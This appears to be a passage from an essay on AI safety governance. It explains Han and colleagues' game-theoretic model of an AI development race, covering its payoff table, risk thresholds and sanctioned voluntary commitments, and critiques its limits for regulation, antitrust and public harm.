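Sacks's advice that the labs should simply agree among themselves works only if they keep the agreement. Han and colleagues studied this kind of problem with a mathematical model of two developers racing to build a dominant AI system. A company could easily cite their paper against regulation because it favours voluntary commitments over penalties for all risk-taking, but the commitments in the model come with sanctions.

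Two developers compete in a race that lasts W rounds on average, and in each round a developer either acts safely or takes risks. Acting safely costs c per round and gives a speed of 1. Taking risks costs nothing and gives a higher speed, s. In each round the developers share a small market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, which they split if they finish together. A developer that takes risks has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

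The researchers mostly used s = 1.5, c = 1, b = 4, W = 100 and B = 10,000. With a 60% chance of disaster, their formulas give a developer these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival acts safely | Rival takes risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer acts safely | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Developer takes risks | 61.0 | 30.8 |

A developer earns more by taking risks, whatever its rival does. If both take risks, each gets 30.8 instead of the 51.0 each would get if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to what Anthropic described when it dropped its promise to pause.

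The dilemma exists only at intermediate levels of risk. When the prize is much larger than the other amounts, two safe developers do better than two reckless ones if the risk p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% when s is 1.5. But developers who copy whoever is doing well settle on safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between those levels, both would do better by being safe, but competition pushes them to be reckless. Below 33%, risk-taking counts as useful innovation in the model, and a rule that punishes it makes both developers worse off.

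A regulator would therefore like to punish risk-taking only in the middle range, but early in a technology's life nobody knows what the risk is. Han and colleagues' solution is to let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that has made it can suffer a sanction for breaking it. They compared five strategies:

- commit and keep the promise, but never punish a cheat;
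- act safely without committing;
- commit and then cheat;
- refuse to commit and take risks openly;
- commit, keep the promise, and punish a partner who cheats.

Developers using the first or last strategy take risks if their rival will not commit, so nobody can exploit their caution. In a population of 100 developers, the more a developer earns, the more likely others are to copy its strategy. The researchers calculated how much time the population would spend on each strategy in the long run.

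At low risk, most developers refused to commit and innovated freely. In the lower part of the middle range, most committed, kept their promises and punished those who didn't. At higher levels of risk, most acted safely without a commitment. Penalising all risk-taking did worse. It suppressed low-risk innovation when punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, and it left too much risk-taking in the middle range when punishment was ineffective and burdensome. The results were similar when an outside institution, such as the EU, rather than the other developer, punished broken promises.

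The sanction works by slowing the cheat down. In the main example, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and that of the honest developer imposing it from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer is now faster. When the sanction slows both developers by the same amount, some cheats survive in the model. Without any sanction, a developer that promises safety and then cheats an honest partner gets 61.0 instead of 51.0 in the table above, so it has an incentive to make the promise and break it. The paper calls these commitments voluntary because a developer can refuse to make them, but they are binding once made, and the paper suggests using legal contracts to enforce them.

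That arrangement resembles INPO, whose members face inspections and higher premiums, or a contract that lets a court fine a company for breaking it. No authority can enforce the White House accord in this way. The arrangement could also violate antitrust law, because in the model one competitor deliberately slows another down. Sacks told the labs to make an agreement and stop asking for an antitrust waiver, but an agreement strong enough to work might need one. An outside institution could apply the sanctions instead, though it would need legal authority and a way to identify cheaters. The model assumes that a developer can see when its partner takes risks, but researchers checking the 2023 pledges often could not tell whether companies had kept them.

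The model also measures social welfare only by what the two developers earn, and in a disaster only the risk-taker loses its winnings. When the chance of disaster is 20%, risk-taking is the better choice in the model, because two reckless developers earn a combined 123.2 per round and two safe ones earn 102. If a single disaster also harmed other people, the expected harm would cancel that advantage over the whole race once the damage reached about 10,600, slightly more than the prize of 10,000. An AI system that could help someone cause an epidemic could do damage far larger than any company's winnings. A developer that openly refused to commit would face no penalty in the model, so protecting the public from it would take a rule that applies even to companies that made no commitment.
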